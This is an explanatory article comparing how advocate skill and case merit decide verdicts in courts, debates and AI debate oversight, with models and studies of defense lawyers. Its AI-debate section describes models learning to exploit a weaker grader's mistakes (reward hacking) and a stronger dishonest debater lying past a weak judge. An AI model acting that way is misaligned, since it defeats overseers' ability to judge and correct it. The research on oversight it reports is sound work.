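# Advocate Skill and Case Merit in Adversarial Adjudication: Evidence from Courts, Debates and AI Oversight

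## What it means for skill or merit to decide a case

In adversarial adjudication, two advocates argue opposite sides of a disputed question and a judge picks a winner. Courts in common-law countries such as England, India and the United States work this way, and so do debating competitions. Since 2018, AI researchers have also studied it as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than the people checking them. The judge is supposed to decide on the strength of the case but hears it mostly through the advocates, some of whom are much better than others.

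### One burglary, two trials

Florida courts once tried the same case twice, first with a very weak advocate for the defense and then with a strong one. Early on June 3, 1961, someone smashed a back window of the Bay Harbor Poolroom near Panama City, drank some beer, broke open the jukebox and the cigarette machine, and left with the coins and some wine. That morning police arrested Clarence Earl Gideon, who lived across the street, in a bar where he had been paying for his drinks in change. He had $25.28 in coins on him. Gideon asked for a lawyer, but the judge said he could appoint one only in a capital case, so Gideon defended himself.

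*The Gideon Trials* (Jacob, 2014) shows from the transcript that Gideon's defense of himself went badly. The main witness, Henry Cook, said he had seen Gideon through the poolroom window. When Gideon tried to catch him in a contradiction, Cook repeated the whole sequence for the jury, from the cigarette machine to the back door to the taxi. Gideon then called a neighbor, Irene Rhodes, who had seen him come out of the alley behind the poolroom and had found a partly full bottle of wine beside the phone booth he used. He also did not know that Florida law at the time allowed drunkenness as a defense to this kind of burglary. The jury convicted him, and the judge gave him five years, the maximum.

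In March 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Gideon v. Wainwright* that states must provide a lawyer to felony defendants too poor to hire one, and it sent the case back to Florida. The second trial, that August, had the same judge, prosecutor and main witness. This time Fred Turner, one of only two experienced criminal trial lawyers in the circuit, argued for Gideon, and the jury acquitted him in less than an hour.

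No lawyer could change whether Gideon had broken into the poolroom two years earlier, but neither jury saw the break-in. Each relied on what the advocates presented, and Turner presented a good deal that Gideon hadn't found or hadn't known how to use. A jury that learns more about what happened ought to be free to reach a different verdict, but a different verdict is much harder to defend when the jury has only heard a better performance. Gideon's second jury got both new information and a better performance.

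### Who goes looking for the evidence

In an adversarial court, the two sides gather the evidence, choose the witnesses and question them. The judge keeps order and decides what the jury may hear. UNODC's *Adversarial versus inquisitorial legal systems* (2018), a United Nations teaching module, compares this judge to a referee, on the rationale that competition between the parties is the best route to the facts. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) quotes an image from the English judge Lord Denning, in which the advocates take turns putting weights into the scales and the judge sees which way the balance tilts. In this image, nobody looks for evidence that neither advocate has presented.

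In the inquisitorial tradition, which France and much of Latin America and Africa follow, the judge leads the inquiry, collects evidence and questions witnesses, while the lawyers mostly react. The US Department of Justice's summary of civil-law systems also describes a more limited role for lawyers. Duke University's commentary concludes that judge-led procedure depends less on the lawyers' skill and resources. That is plausible, but the conclusion is based on the system's design, not on measurements. Judge-led procedure also depends heavily on the judge's competence and impartiality. Most countries mix the inquisitorial and adversarial models.

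The difference mattered to Gideon. Irene Rhodes was available for the second trial, and her testimony would have supported Cook's, but the prosecution didn't call her and Turner chose not to, so the second jury never heard her. An investigating judge who had read the first transcript would presumably have sent for her. Gideon came closest to confessing in a report that a probation officer prepared after the first conviction to help the judge choose a sentence. In it he admitted taking the goods but insisted he had found the back door open. Duke University counts such reports, in the federal courts, as an inquisitorial feature of American practice. Turner expected the judge to exclude the admission at the second trial, but nobody raised it, and he later told Jacob he had been lucky.

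A judge who occasionally helps the weaker side is a poor substitute for an advocate. Before 1963 many American lawyers assumed that a trial judge would make up for a missing defense lawyer, and Gideon's judge still believed twenty-five years later that this had mostly worked. But at the first trial he had cut Gideon off when Gideon asked whether the owner ever left the poolroom unlocked, which bore directly on whether anyone had "broken" in.

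### Truth, merit, skill and effort

People who say that "the better case won" or "the better lawyer won" tend to run several things together. Four need separating.

*Truth* is what is actually the case, which here means whether Gideon broke in. Jacob thinks he quite likely did. The admission to the probation officer is decent evidence, at least that Gideon took the goods. Jacob's argument from the plea deal is weaker. Turner had urged Gideon to accept a deal for time already served, and Jacob holds that no competent lawyer would urge this on an innocent client. But an innocent man facing a return to prison might well be better off taking a certain release, and a lawyer could reasonably tell him so. Jacob also represented Florida against Gideon in the Supreme Court and later became Turner's friend, so he may have been inclined to believe in both Gideon's guilt and Turner's brilliance.

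*Merit* is how well the available evidence and law support a side, whoever argues it. The side with more merit is usually right about the facts, but not always. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a guilty defendant facing thin evidence has the better case, and a jury that acquits him has judged the merit correctly even though he is guilty. Available evidence includes evidence that nobody presented. Rhodes's testimony could have been obtained in 1963, so it counts toward the merit of the prosecution's case even though no juror heard it. A researcher who judges merit only from the trial record will miss evidence like this and will blame a weak case for a result caused by weak lawyering.

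*Advocate skill* is what an advocate adds to a side's chance of winning, with the case held fixed. The result depends on the *skill gap*, the difference in skill between the two advocates, as Gideon's second trial shows. One police officer testified, almost certainly by mistake, that twelve bottles of Coke had gone missing from the poolroom. Turner asked several witnesses whether Gideon had been carrying any Cokes. In his closing argument, he suggested that the burglars were Cook's young friends, driving home from an all-night dance in an old Chevrolet, with Cook as the lookout. He had skipped his opening statement, so the prosecutors first heard this theory when it was too late to call witnesses against it. The strategy was clever, but it also depended on the prosecutors' failure to check their own list of stolen goods.

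*Effort and resources* are the hours, money, staff and access an advocate brings to a case. Turner received no fee and had less than a month to prepare, because the judge refused to postpone the trial. He still interviewed the witnesses, and he picked pears with Cook's mother in her backyard to learn more about her son. A much less talented lawyer could have done the same work with enough time and willingness.

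Some advantages are hard to classify. Gideon wanted the trial moved to another city, but Turner talked him out of it by pointing out that he would know three out of four jurors in Panama City, and they would know him. Turner ended up with three gamblers on a jury of six, which suited a defense that explained the coins as gambling money. Choosing those jurors took skill, but it relied on local knowledge that would have helped little in Tallahassee. Jacob considers it debatable whether Tobias Simon, an outstanding Miami lawyer whom Gideon had turned away, could have won the case. So a lawyer's skill may vary from court to court.

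Economists who model lawsuits often use fewer terms. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) make success depend on two main factors, the true degree of fault and the effort each side invests. They count an outcome as just when the plaintiff's relative success equals the defendant's degree of fault. Their model is useful for asking whether spending distorts results, but less so for Gideon's case, where the evidence could diverge from the fault and two lawyers could get very different results from the same month of work. Separating skill from effort also matters for remedies, because extra money and time can close a gap in effort but may do little about a gap in skill.

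Two trials can't show how much of the second verdict was due to Turner. The jurors were different, Gideon testified only the second time, and the officer's mistake about the Cokes helped the defense. Jacob is confident that skill made the difference, and he's probably right, but he is judging from the transcripts as an experienced lawyer, not from a rerun of the trial with the same jury and a mediocre advocate.

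### Why an effect of skill is not by itself an error

Suppose police charge a man with a burglary he didn't commit. He was working a night shift thirty miles away, and one colleague remembers him there. A careless lawyer never finds the colleague, and the jury convicts. A good lawyer finds her, and the jury acquits. Now suppose the man is guilty and an honest passer-by saw him climb out of the window. The careless lawyer doesn't challenge the passer-by's testimony, and the jury convicts. The good lawyer makes an innocent confusion over dates look like a lie, and the jury acquits. The good lawyer turned a conviction into an acquittal in both cases, so someone who counts only verdicts can't tell that skill led to the right verdict in the first case and the wrong one in the second.

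Turner did something close to both with a single witness, Cook. His investigation led him to J.D. Henderson, the grocer whose store housed the phone booth. Henderson testified that soon after the break-in, Cook had said only that the man looked like Gideon. This was real information about how sure Cook had been, and the first jury never heard it. Turner also asked Cook whether he had ever been convicted of a felony. Cook replied that he had once stolen a car and got probation, and Turner then had him agree that he had denied under oath at the first trial having any such conviction. Cook's original answer had been accurate, because a juvenile court had handled the car theft and it wasn't a felony, but the exchange sounded like an admission of perjury. Neither Turner nor the prosecutor knew about the error. When the prosecutor finally started to clear it up, the judge sustained Turner's objection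 to the question.

So the jurors had one good reason to doubt Cook and one bad one, and they never had to say which persuaded them. (Cook was honest about the felony, but he may not have been honest throughout. Turner told Jacob decades later that he thought Cook was lying about having seen the back door.) A finding that better lawyers win more often is ambiguous in the same way. It shows that skill matters, but not whether it left the judges better or worse informed.

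### What an observer can see

Resolving the ambiguity requires some independent evidence of the truth, or at least of the merit, and settings where people argue before judges differ a lot in how much of either they reveal. Courts produce many verdicts with real stakes, but outsiders rarely learn what actually happened. No one else ever stood trial for the poolroom break-in, and although lawyers have discussed the case for half a century, the best available answer is still "quite likely."

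In competitive debate, the organizers assign the sides, so a strong team can't pick the easier one. This avoids a problem in studies of courts, where good lawyers may attract good cases. But many debate motions concern policy or values and have no true answer to check the result against. On such motions, an observer can learn which team the adjudicators found better, but not whether debate leads them to the truth.

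Experiments with AI systems usually use questions whose answers the researchers already know, though some, such as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), use subjective questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues took reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and gave the text to the debaters but not to the judge. They could then make the same two models swap answers and argue again, which a court cannot do with the parties to a lawsuit. Nobody needs a debate to settle a question with a known answer, so experiments that use such questions are informative only if their results also hold when the answer is unknown.

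### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a less capable or less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Developers currently train AI systems partly on judgments of their output, which breaks down when the judge can't tell good output from output that merely looks good. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a practical problem, because a natural way to train a new model is to have the previous, weaker model grade its output, and the new model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Debate adds an opponent whose job is to point out those mistakes. To test whether the opponent helps, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can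 question it but hears no opposing argument.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, made the first proposal, and rested it on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also assumed that the debaters would be about equally strong. This matters because a judge sees only a small part of the argument. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree if each debater picks the best available reply. If one debater is much stronger, a point may go unanswered only because the other couldn't find the answer, so the stronger debater can get away with lies. Irving and colleagues thought equality would be easy to arrange, because a developer can have a model argue against a copy of itself (self-play). Researchers still work mostly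 on this basis. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define debate as a contest between equally capable systems and use the same model on both sides.

Two copies of the same model can be unequal if they have different jobs. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, and in early runs the critic won almost every time, until they limited how many words it could use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) starts from a theoretical version of the same imbalance, in which a dishonest debater can, with little computation, set an honest opponent a problem too hard for any feasible computation. It is therefore risky to depend on perfect equality between the two sides, in AI debate as in court.

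The reader needs to estimate how much more skilled the advocate for the wrong side can be before the judge picks that side more often than the right one. This depends on the *true-side advantage*, the gain in the chance of winning that comes from being on the true side when the advocates are equally skilled. If that advantage and the skill gap are measured in the same unit, such as Elo points (used in chess ratings), truth wins more often than not as long as the advantage is larger than the gap. In most court cases, merit has to stand in for truth because it is all anyone can assess. Winning more often than not is also a low standard. A criminal court that convicted the right person only 51 percent of the time would be unacceptable, so the skill gap a procedure can tolerate in practice is smaller than the gap at which it starts to favor the wrong side.

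## Measuring skill and merit on one scale

Elo points come from the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for tournament chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it predicts how often one player will beat the other. Khan and colleagues rated their AI debaters this way. The arithmetic works just as well for barristers, although they face the same opponents again far less often.

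### The working model

Take two advocates, A and B, and let x be A's skill minus B's in Elo points. If A has the true side, add the true-side advantage to x. If A has the false side, subtract it. Then:

chance that A wins = 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400))

The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*). Under these conventions, every 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and a lead of about 120 points doubles them.

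Katz, in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (1988), built a model of trials with the same structure long before anyone proposed AI debate. The plaintiff wins if her arguments plus the merits of her case outweigh the defendant's arguments plus a random element, which includes factors such as the judge's biases. Katz measures merits as the number of arguments the plaintiff has before either side does any research.

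Suppose the advocate on the false side (the "liar", though he may be sincere) is s points more skilled than his opponent, and being on the true side is worth t points. For him x = s − t, and the formula puts his probability of winning above one half exactly when x is above zero, which means his skill advantage exceeds the true-side advantage.

If arguing the true side is worth 200 points, that side wins 76 percent of the time against an equally skilled opponent and 64 percent against one who is 100 points stronger. Its win rate falls to 50 percent when the opponent is 200 points stronger and 24 percent at 400 points. Skill gaps lower the true side's overall win rate even if a coin toss decides who argues for it. When the advocates are 200 points apart, the true side wins 91 percent of the time with the stronger advocate and 50 percent with the weaker one. The average is about 70 percent,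 compared with 76 percent when the advocates are equal.

An observer can measure both quantities by having the same two advocates swap sides over many questions. If advocate A wins 85 percent of the time on the true side and 36 percent on the false side, those rates correspond to +300 and −100 points. The midpoint, 100, is A's lead in skill, and half the distance between them, 200, is the true-side advantage. Khan and colleagues swap sides and average the win rates, because some answers are easier to defend than others. In this example, averaging before converting to points gives 60 percent, or a lead of only 74 points. Ratings fitted to averaged win rates will therefore understate skill gaps when the side matters a lot.

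A fixed number of points does much more in a close case than in a one-sided one. Fifty extra points take an advocate from 50 to 57 percent, but from 93.4 only to 95 percent. Katz explains why: an extra argument changes the result only when it outweighs the luck running against it, and small amounts of luck are more common than large ones. He concludes that litigants will spend more on close cases, where spending has the most effect. (A client who is already at 93.4 percent may still think the points worth buying, since they cut his risk of losing by about a quarter.)

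Katz also varies the size of the random element. A judge who is twice as erratic halves every difference in points. A true-side advantage of 200 becomes 100, so the true side beats an equally skilled opponent only 64 percent of the time. But a liar's lead of 200 also becomes 100, so the same two advocates still break even. A more consistent judge is more accurate when the true-side advantage exceeds the liar's lead, and less accurate when the lead is larger.

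### Truth and effort as exponents

Economists usually write the contest as a ratio. Let F be the defendant's degree of fault, between 0 and 1, and let P and D be the plaintiff's and the defendant's effort. A general version of the function is:

plaintiff's chance = F^β P^α / (F^β P^α + (1−F)^β D^α)

The exponents α and β set how decisive effort and truth are, respectively. In *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, Osório and Luppi (2019) write Hirshleifer and Osborne's function with an exponent on effort alone, which sets β to 1. Hirshleifer and Osborne find that both justice and the cost of litigation depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault, and writing both exponents makes that comparison explicit.

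Suppose F is 0.76 and β is 1. If both sides make the same effort, the plaintiff wins 76 percent of the time, the same as with a 200-point advantage. To bring her down to 50 percent, the defendant needs about 3.2 times her effort if α is 1, ten times if α is 0.5, and 1.8 times if α is 2. With equal efforts, the plaintiff's 76 percent is exactly just by Hirshleifer and Osborne's standard, but someone checking answers against a known truth would count the judge as wrong 24 percent of the time.

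This is the same kind of model, even though truth and effort multiply. The plaintiff's odds are (F/(1−F))^β × (P/D)^α, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for truth and another for effort. *Inside the West Wing* (2022), a study of lobbying, derives both kinds of formula from how evidence grows with effort. If evidence grows with the logarithm of effort, the result is the ratio formula. If it grows in direct proportion to effort, the result is an exponential formula like Elo's.

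The ratio and Elo versions differ mainly in what goes into their terms. In the ratio version only relative effort counts, so doubling a side's effort has the same effect whether it goes from ten hours to twenty or from a thousand to two thousand. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose against one that makes any. Lawyers' skill has no term of its own, but Osório and Luppi suggest representing a better lawyer by a higher exponent on that side's effort, so that skill multiplies the value of work. In the Elo version skill is a fixed bonus that apparently doesn't depend on how much the advocate prepares.

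The parties also choose how much effort to make, and they do so with the merits in mind. Chen (2018), in *Essays on Civil Litigation and Contest Theory*, models two litigants with the same stakes and the same costs of effort. When each pays its own costs, both make the same effort however lopsided the case, so the odds depend only on the prior advantage. When the loser has to reimburse some of the winner's costs, the side with the stronger case works harder than its opponent and wins even more often. If real litigation worked this way, greater effort would seldom win a weak case.

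That assumes equal costs, though. Katz shows that a party with cheaper legal help spends more on it and wins more often, which favors companies that are regularly in court over people who sue once in their lives. In his model, a plaintiff can have the stronger case and still be less likely to win than the defendant. Chen's "prior advantage" can also include the judge's biases as well as merit.

### Three meanings of "skill decides"

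The claim that skill decides cases might mean that a typical skill gap shifts the odds a lot, that skill accounts for most of the variation in winning chances from case to case, or that many verdicts would flip if the advocates were equal. The three invented courts below show how much these can differ. In each court, the stronger advocate is equally likely to have the better or the worse case.

| Court | Lead of the better case (points) | Skill gap (points) | Stronger advocate's chance in an even case | Share of variation due to skill | Verdicts that would flip with equal advocates |
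|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided cases, similar advocates | 460 | 50 | 57% | 1% | 2% |
| Even cases, similar advocates | 0 | 50 | 57% | 100% | 7% |
| Lopsided cases, unequal advocates | 460 | 200 | 76% | 16% | 8% |

The two courts with similar advocates could employ the same people, and a skill gap is worth the same number of points in both. Yet skill accounts for 1 percent of the variation in one court and all of it in the other, because merit varies only in the first. In the court with unequal advocates, skill accounts for only 16 percent of the variation, but more verdicts depend on it than in the court where it accounts for all the variation.

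The share of variation explained by skill also depends on which outcome is measured. The table measures variation in winning chances, on the Elo scale. If we measure the verdicts themselves, each a win or a loss, skill explains only about 2 percent of the variation in the court with even cases, and the rest is luck. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could greatly overestimate or underestimate how much lawyers matter.

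The count of flipped verdicts comes closest to what a litigant wants to know, but it's the hardest to observe because it compares a trial with an imaginary one that has different advocates and the same luck. Rerunning the trial doesn't provide this comparison, because the luck would change too. In an evenly balanced case, two trials with the same equally matched lawyers will disagree half the time, which is another reason to be cautious about Gideon's two verdicts.

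### Why close cases reach trial

Most disputes end without a trial, and Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that those that reach trial are systematically different from the rest. Klerman and Lee explain the reasoning in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). In their account, disputes lie on a line ordered by how badly the defendant behaved, and the legal standard is a point on that line. The plaintiff wins only if the defendant's behavior was worse than the standard, but each party can only roughly estimate where the case lies. They go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the extra cost of a trial, as a share of the sum at stake.

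Suppose a dispute is over $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides together $20,000 more than settling. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chances is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If she places the case right on the legal standard, she puts her chances at 50 percent. If he places it one standard error lower, he puts them at 16 percent, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If each had placed the case two standard errors lower, they would disagree about the facts just as much, but she would put her chances at about 2 percent and he would put them close to zero, so they would settle.

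Priest and Klein are best known for a further prediction, that plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials. Lee and Klerman, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016), showed that this follows from the model only in the limit where the parties forecast almost perfectly and almost nothing goes to trial. Priest and Klein thought American courts were near that limit because they took the settlement rate to be 99 percent. Later research puts the American rate at around two-thirds, because judges dispose of many cases on motions, and rates in other countries are often 20 percent or less. Nearly every study finds that plaintiffs' win rate at trial is not 50 percent. Siegelman and Waldfogel, in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), tested the model on trial rates and win rates together and found that it fitted four of six types of case.

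The more basic claim, that trials are not a random sample, has held up much better, although the selection doesn't always favor close cases. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review the files of both settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that didn't. One explanation is that doctors know more than their patients about what went wrong and settle the claims they expect to lose. The claims left for trial would then be weak for the plaintiff, but not necessarily close. However, one study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection.

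Where selection does favor close cases, trials exaggerate how much depends on skill. Take 100 disputes, 80 of them lopsided by 460 points and 20 even, with advocates 50 points apart. If all 100 went to trial, equalizing the advocates would flip about 3 verdicts. If instead ten of the even cases and five of the lopsided ones go to trial, it would flip more than 5 percent of the verdicts, nearly twice the rate. (Skill may still matter in the other 85, because lawyers bargain over settlements with the likely verdict in mind.)

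Selection can also hide the effect of skill. Parties who can judge both the lawyers and the evidence will settle when one side has a clear advantage in skill and merit combined. Many of the cases that go to trial will then pair a strong lawyer with a weak case. In the extreme, each side has an even chance in every trial, so the best and worst lawyers both win half their trials. A study comparing their win rates would find no effect of skill, even though swapping the lawyers would change many of the verdicts.

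Plea bargaining probably does something similar in criminal courts. Defendants who face overwhelming evidence have good reason to take a deal, and prosecutors with hardly any evidence have good reason to drop the charge, so the contested cases should be closer than average. But defendants usually know whether they are guilty and prosecutors don't, which could skew which cases reach trial, as it seems to in malpractice. The closest thing to a direct test comes from thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time ignored settlements in private prosecutions and took jury verdicts anyway. Klerman and Lee report that defendants were guilty in 82 percent of the litigated cases and 37 percent of the settled ones. The direction of this large difference seems inconsistent with their later remark that the accusers in this study had a low win rate at trial.

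### What would break the additive model

The model assumes that the true side is worth the same number of points to every advocate, but it may be worth more to some than to others. A skilled advocate may get more out of a good case than an unskilled advocate does, or may be the only one who can make a bad case look respectable. Katz notes that good merits may make arguments cheaper to produce but can also leave counsel with less to do, as when a change from negligence to strict liability helps injured consumers and simplifies the issues. Researchers can allow for these differences by giving each advocate separate ratings for true and false sides. The break-even rule then compares the honest advocate's rating on the true side with the liar's rating on the false side.

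The effect of skill or effort may also be limited. In the Elo formula, a large enough skill advantage makes victory almost certain, however weak the case. Osório and Luppi propose a function in which part of each side's argument is solid and the opponent can use the rest. If 90 percent of the honest side's argument is solid and 60 percent of the liar's is, the liar needs four times his opponent's effort to win half the cases, and even unlimited effort would win him only 60 percent. If real judges behave like this, extrapolating from tests with modest skill gaps will overstate the danger of very large gaps.

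A single rating per advocate also implies that results from some pairings predict results in others. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) shows that a family of ratio formulas follows from two assumptions: more effort always helps, and the relative chances of two contestants don't depend on who else is competing. Under these formulas, if A beats B 76 percent of the time and B beats C 76 percent of the time, A should beat C 91 percent of the time. If C often beats A instead, perhaps because C's style unsettles A, no set of ratings will fit all three results.

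Skill at a task cannot be inferred directly from general ability. Engels and colleagues model skill as flat below some minimum of general ability, rising above it, and flat again once further ability no longer helps. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, for example, always draw, even if one has much greater general ability. A model that scores far above another on general benchmarks might therefore be much better at debate or no better.

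Engels and colleagues also warn that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true. If the true answers in an experiment happen to be the easy ones, the measured true-side advantage will be too large. Even an accurate average can hide differences between questions. Suppose arguing the true side adds 400 points on half the questions and nothing on the rest, for an average of 200. Against a liar rated 200 points higher, the true side wins half the time overall, as the average predicts, but it wins 76 percent of the time on the first kind of question and 24 percent on the second.

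## Comparing public defenders with appointed and retained lawyers

Because courts don't retry cases with the lawyers' sides swapped, researchers compare different lawyers who handle similar cases. American criminal courts are well suited to this because *Gideon v. Wainwright* required states to provide lawyers for poor defendants but didn't specify how, and many counties now use both public defenders and appointed private lawyers. Most studies compare the average results of each type of lawyer rather than the differences between individuals of the same type.

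### Three kinds of defense lawyer

*Public defenders* earn a salary from a government office or a nonprofit organization and represent only people who can't afford a lawyer. *Appointed lawyers*, also called assigned counsel, have private practices and take some of these cases from the court for a fee. *Retained lawyers* work for clients who choose and pay them. *Who's better at defending criminals?* (Cohen, 2014) cites a 2000 survey of the 100 most populous counties, in which defenders handled 82 percent of the publicly funded cases and appointed lawyers 15 percent. Lawyers on fixed contracts handled the rest, and Cohen counts them as appointed.

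One could argue for almost any ranking of the three types of lawyer. Public defenders specialize in criminal law, often have investigators on staff, and deal with the same prosecutors every week. They also have heavy caseloads and work in courts that try to finish cases quickly. Retained lawyers depend less on the goodwill of judges and prosecutors but may spend much of their time on divorces and wills. Some appointed lawyers are recent graduates who want trial experience.

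### Why the raw comparisons mislead

Clients who can pay for a lawyer differ from clients who can't in ways that affect the result. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) describes these differences in Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio and relies almost entirely on appointed lawyers. Clients with appointed lawyers lived in poorer neighborhoods, had longer felony records and got out on bond less often than clients with retained lawyers. But they tended to face less serious felony charges, which alone would suggest better results for them.

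Bail matters because a defendant in jail has a strong reason to take any plea deal that gets him out sooner. *Indigent Injustice* (Duhart Clarke, Zottola and colleagues, 2024) combined results from multiple studies and found that the odds of release before trial were about a third as high for defendants with publicly funded lawyers as for those with retained lawyers. The lawyers may account for some of that difference, but most of it is probably due to defendants' differing ability to pay bail.

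Researchers usually adjust statistically for whatever the court records contain, and they reach different conclusions. Cohen used felony cases that the 75 most populous counties closed in May 2004 and May 2006, about 80 percent of which had a publicly funded lawyer, according to UNC School of Government's *Research on Indigent Defense* (2020). He found that public defenders and retained lawyers got similar verdicts and sentences, while appointed lawyers did worse than public defenders.

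Hoffman, Rubin and Shepherd (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Public Defender Effectiveness*, found nearly the opposite ranking in 3,777 felony cases filed in Denver in 2002. Appointed lawyers did as well as retained ones, and public defenders did worse than both. Defenders' clients received sentences almost five years longer on average than retained lawyers' clients, and almost three years longer when the charges were equally serious. A few very long sentences could change these averages considerably, because the researchers counted a life sentence as 110 years and an acquittal as zero, and only 887 defendants received any incarceration.

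Hoffman and colleagues think the public defenders had weaker cases. Retained lawyers handled 29 percent of cases overall but 42 percent of those in the most serious class, which suggests that many "indigent" defendants can find money for a lawyer when they badly need one. An innocent defendant would have good reason to borrow from family, while one who was filmed committing the crime might reasonably save the money and take the public defender.

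This is plausible, but the researchers had no measure of the evidence in any case, and their data also lacked bail status and prior record. Their own result for appointed lawyers counts against the explanation. Denver's courts appoint private lawyers for poor defendants whom the defenders' office can't represent because of a conflict of interest, such as having once represented a witness. Those clients could have borrowed from their families too. If the guilty stayed with free lawyers and the innocent paid, the appointed lawyers should have done badly as well. (With only 214 appointed cases, this is a hint and no more.)

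The Denver study also found that defenders and retained lawyers were equally likely to lose at trial, and concluded that the gap arises in plea bargaining. But only 95 of the cases went to trial, too few to rule out a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. There is also little reason, given how disputes settle, to think that the two groups' trial cases were comparable.

Duhart Clarke and colleagues combined 41 studies covering more than 2.4 million cases. The odds of conviction were 1.34 times as high for defendants with publicly funded lawyers as for those with retained lawyers. If courts convicted 60 percent of retained lawyers' clients, they would convict about 67 percent of publicly funded lawyers' clients. The odds were 0.63 times as high for public defenders' clients as for appointed lawyers' clients. These averages may not describe any actual court, because results varied between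 studies far more than chance would explain. The gap between publicly funded and retained lawyers could come entirely from appointed lawyers, if defenders do as well as retained lawyers and appointed lawyers do worse, as Cohen found.

Duhart Clarke and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of poor defendants mainly to biased courts rather than to their lawyers. They argue that public defenders and appointed lawyers work so differently that their results would differ more if the lawyers were the problem. The two types do get similar results on several outcomes, but on convictions they differ by about 80 Elo points, compared with about 50 between publicly funded and retained lawyers. Many of the original studies also didn't report the charges, so the combined figures can't show whether poor defendants do worse because judges are biased or because their cases are weaker.

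### The same lawyer, hired or appointed

Agan and colleagues had a better way to separate the lawyer's effect from the client's. In Bexar County, 67 percent of the lawyers in their data worked on both appointed and retained cases in the same year. Appointed lawyers there are picked from a rotating list or because they happen to be in the courtroom, and they can't turn the client down. The researchers could therefore compare how the same lawyer did in the two roles, using 64,209 felony charges from 2005 to 2013.

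Clients with appointed lawyers were 18.3 percentage points more likely to be convicted than clients with retained lawyers. Differences between the cases, such as the charge, the defendant's record and the judge, accounted for about 44 percent of this gap. Another 46 percent was a difference between the same lawyer's appointed and retained cases in the same year. Differences between the lawyers who do the two kinds of work accounted for only about a tenth, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

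Conviction rates still differ by about 8 percentage points between the same lawyer's appointed and retained clients. Retained clients were convicted roughly 37 percent of the time, so this gap is equivalent to about 60 Elo points. A lawyer's ability doesn't depend on who pays, so something else must explain the gap, and the most obvious candidate is effort. The county paid a flat $500 for some guilty pleas, which covers two and a half hours of work at $200 an hour, the typical private rate in San Antonio. One local firm charged private clients $1,000 to $4,000 for a minor marijuana case, enough for five to twenty hours at the same rate.

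The lawyers' behavior fits this explanation. They finished their appointed cases 13 percent faster than their retained ones, and in a 2010 survey they reported holding fewer hearings, filing fewer motions and spending fewer hours on appointed cases. In 2009 the county began offering a flat fee for dismissals as well as pleas, and results for appointed clients then improved slightly. Agan and colleagues treat this last finding as only suggestive.

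Even when the same lawyer handles both appointed and retained cases, the cases themselves may differ. Hoffman's worry about defendants who know they will lose applies here too, because such a client might accept by appointment a lawyer whom a more hopeful client would have paid. To check, Agan and colleagues used the Great Recession, which left more people unable to pay for a lawyer in neighborhoods that relied on harder-hit industries. They concluded that hidden differences between cases probably play a small role. They also considered whether clients do better with lawyers they have chosen. Appointed lawyers who resembled the ones clients choose, in race, sex, experience or nearness to home, did little better than other appointed lawyers.

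They count release before trial as a characteristic of the case, although a lawyer who argues well at the bail hearing can win that release. The 44 percent that they attribute to the cases may therefore include some of the lawyers' work.

### One murder defendant in five

The most informative studies use courts that give similar defendants different types of lawyer for reasons unrelated to their cases. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied 3,157 defendants from 1994 to 2005 in one such court, in Philadelphia. Until 1993 the city's public defenders took almost every kind of case except murder, which judges gave to private lawyers. Since April of that year, a clerk has logged murder defendants who can't afford a lawyer and assigned every fifth one to the public defenders. The rest get appointed lawyers.

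Many defendants didn't keep the type of lawyer they were assigned in the log. Some hired their own, and public defenders had to give up other cases because of conflicts of interest, taking replacements from the appointed group. At the formal arraignment, defenders represented 59.2 percent of the defendants first assigned to them and 15.5 percent of the other defendants. If Anderson and Heaton had compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, they would have reintroduced the selection bias that random assignment was meant to remove.

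They compared the groups as the clerk first assigned them and then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2 percent of the defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those first assigned to defenders, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment changed the type of lawyer for only about 44 percent of defendants (59.2 minus 15.5). Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 percentage points for those defendants.

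After further adjustment for age, record, charges and similar factors, the estimate is 16 points, a 62 percent reduction in life sentences. Defenders also cut expected time in prison by 24 percent, from about 11 years to a little over 8, and murder convictions by 19 percent. Anderson and Heaton found no significant difference in the number of charges that led to conviction, or in the chance of conviction on at least one charge.

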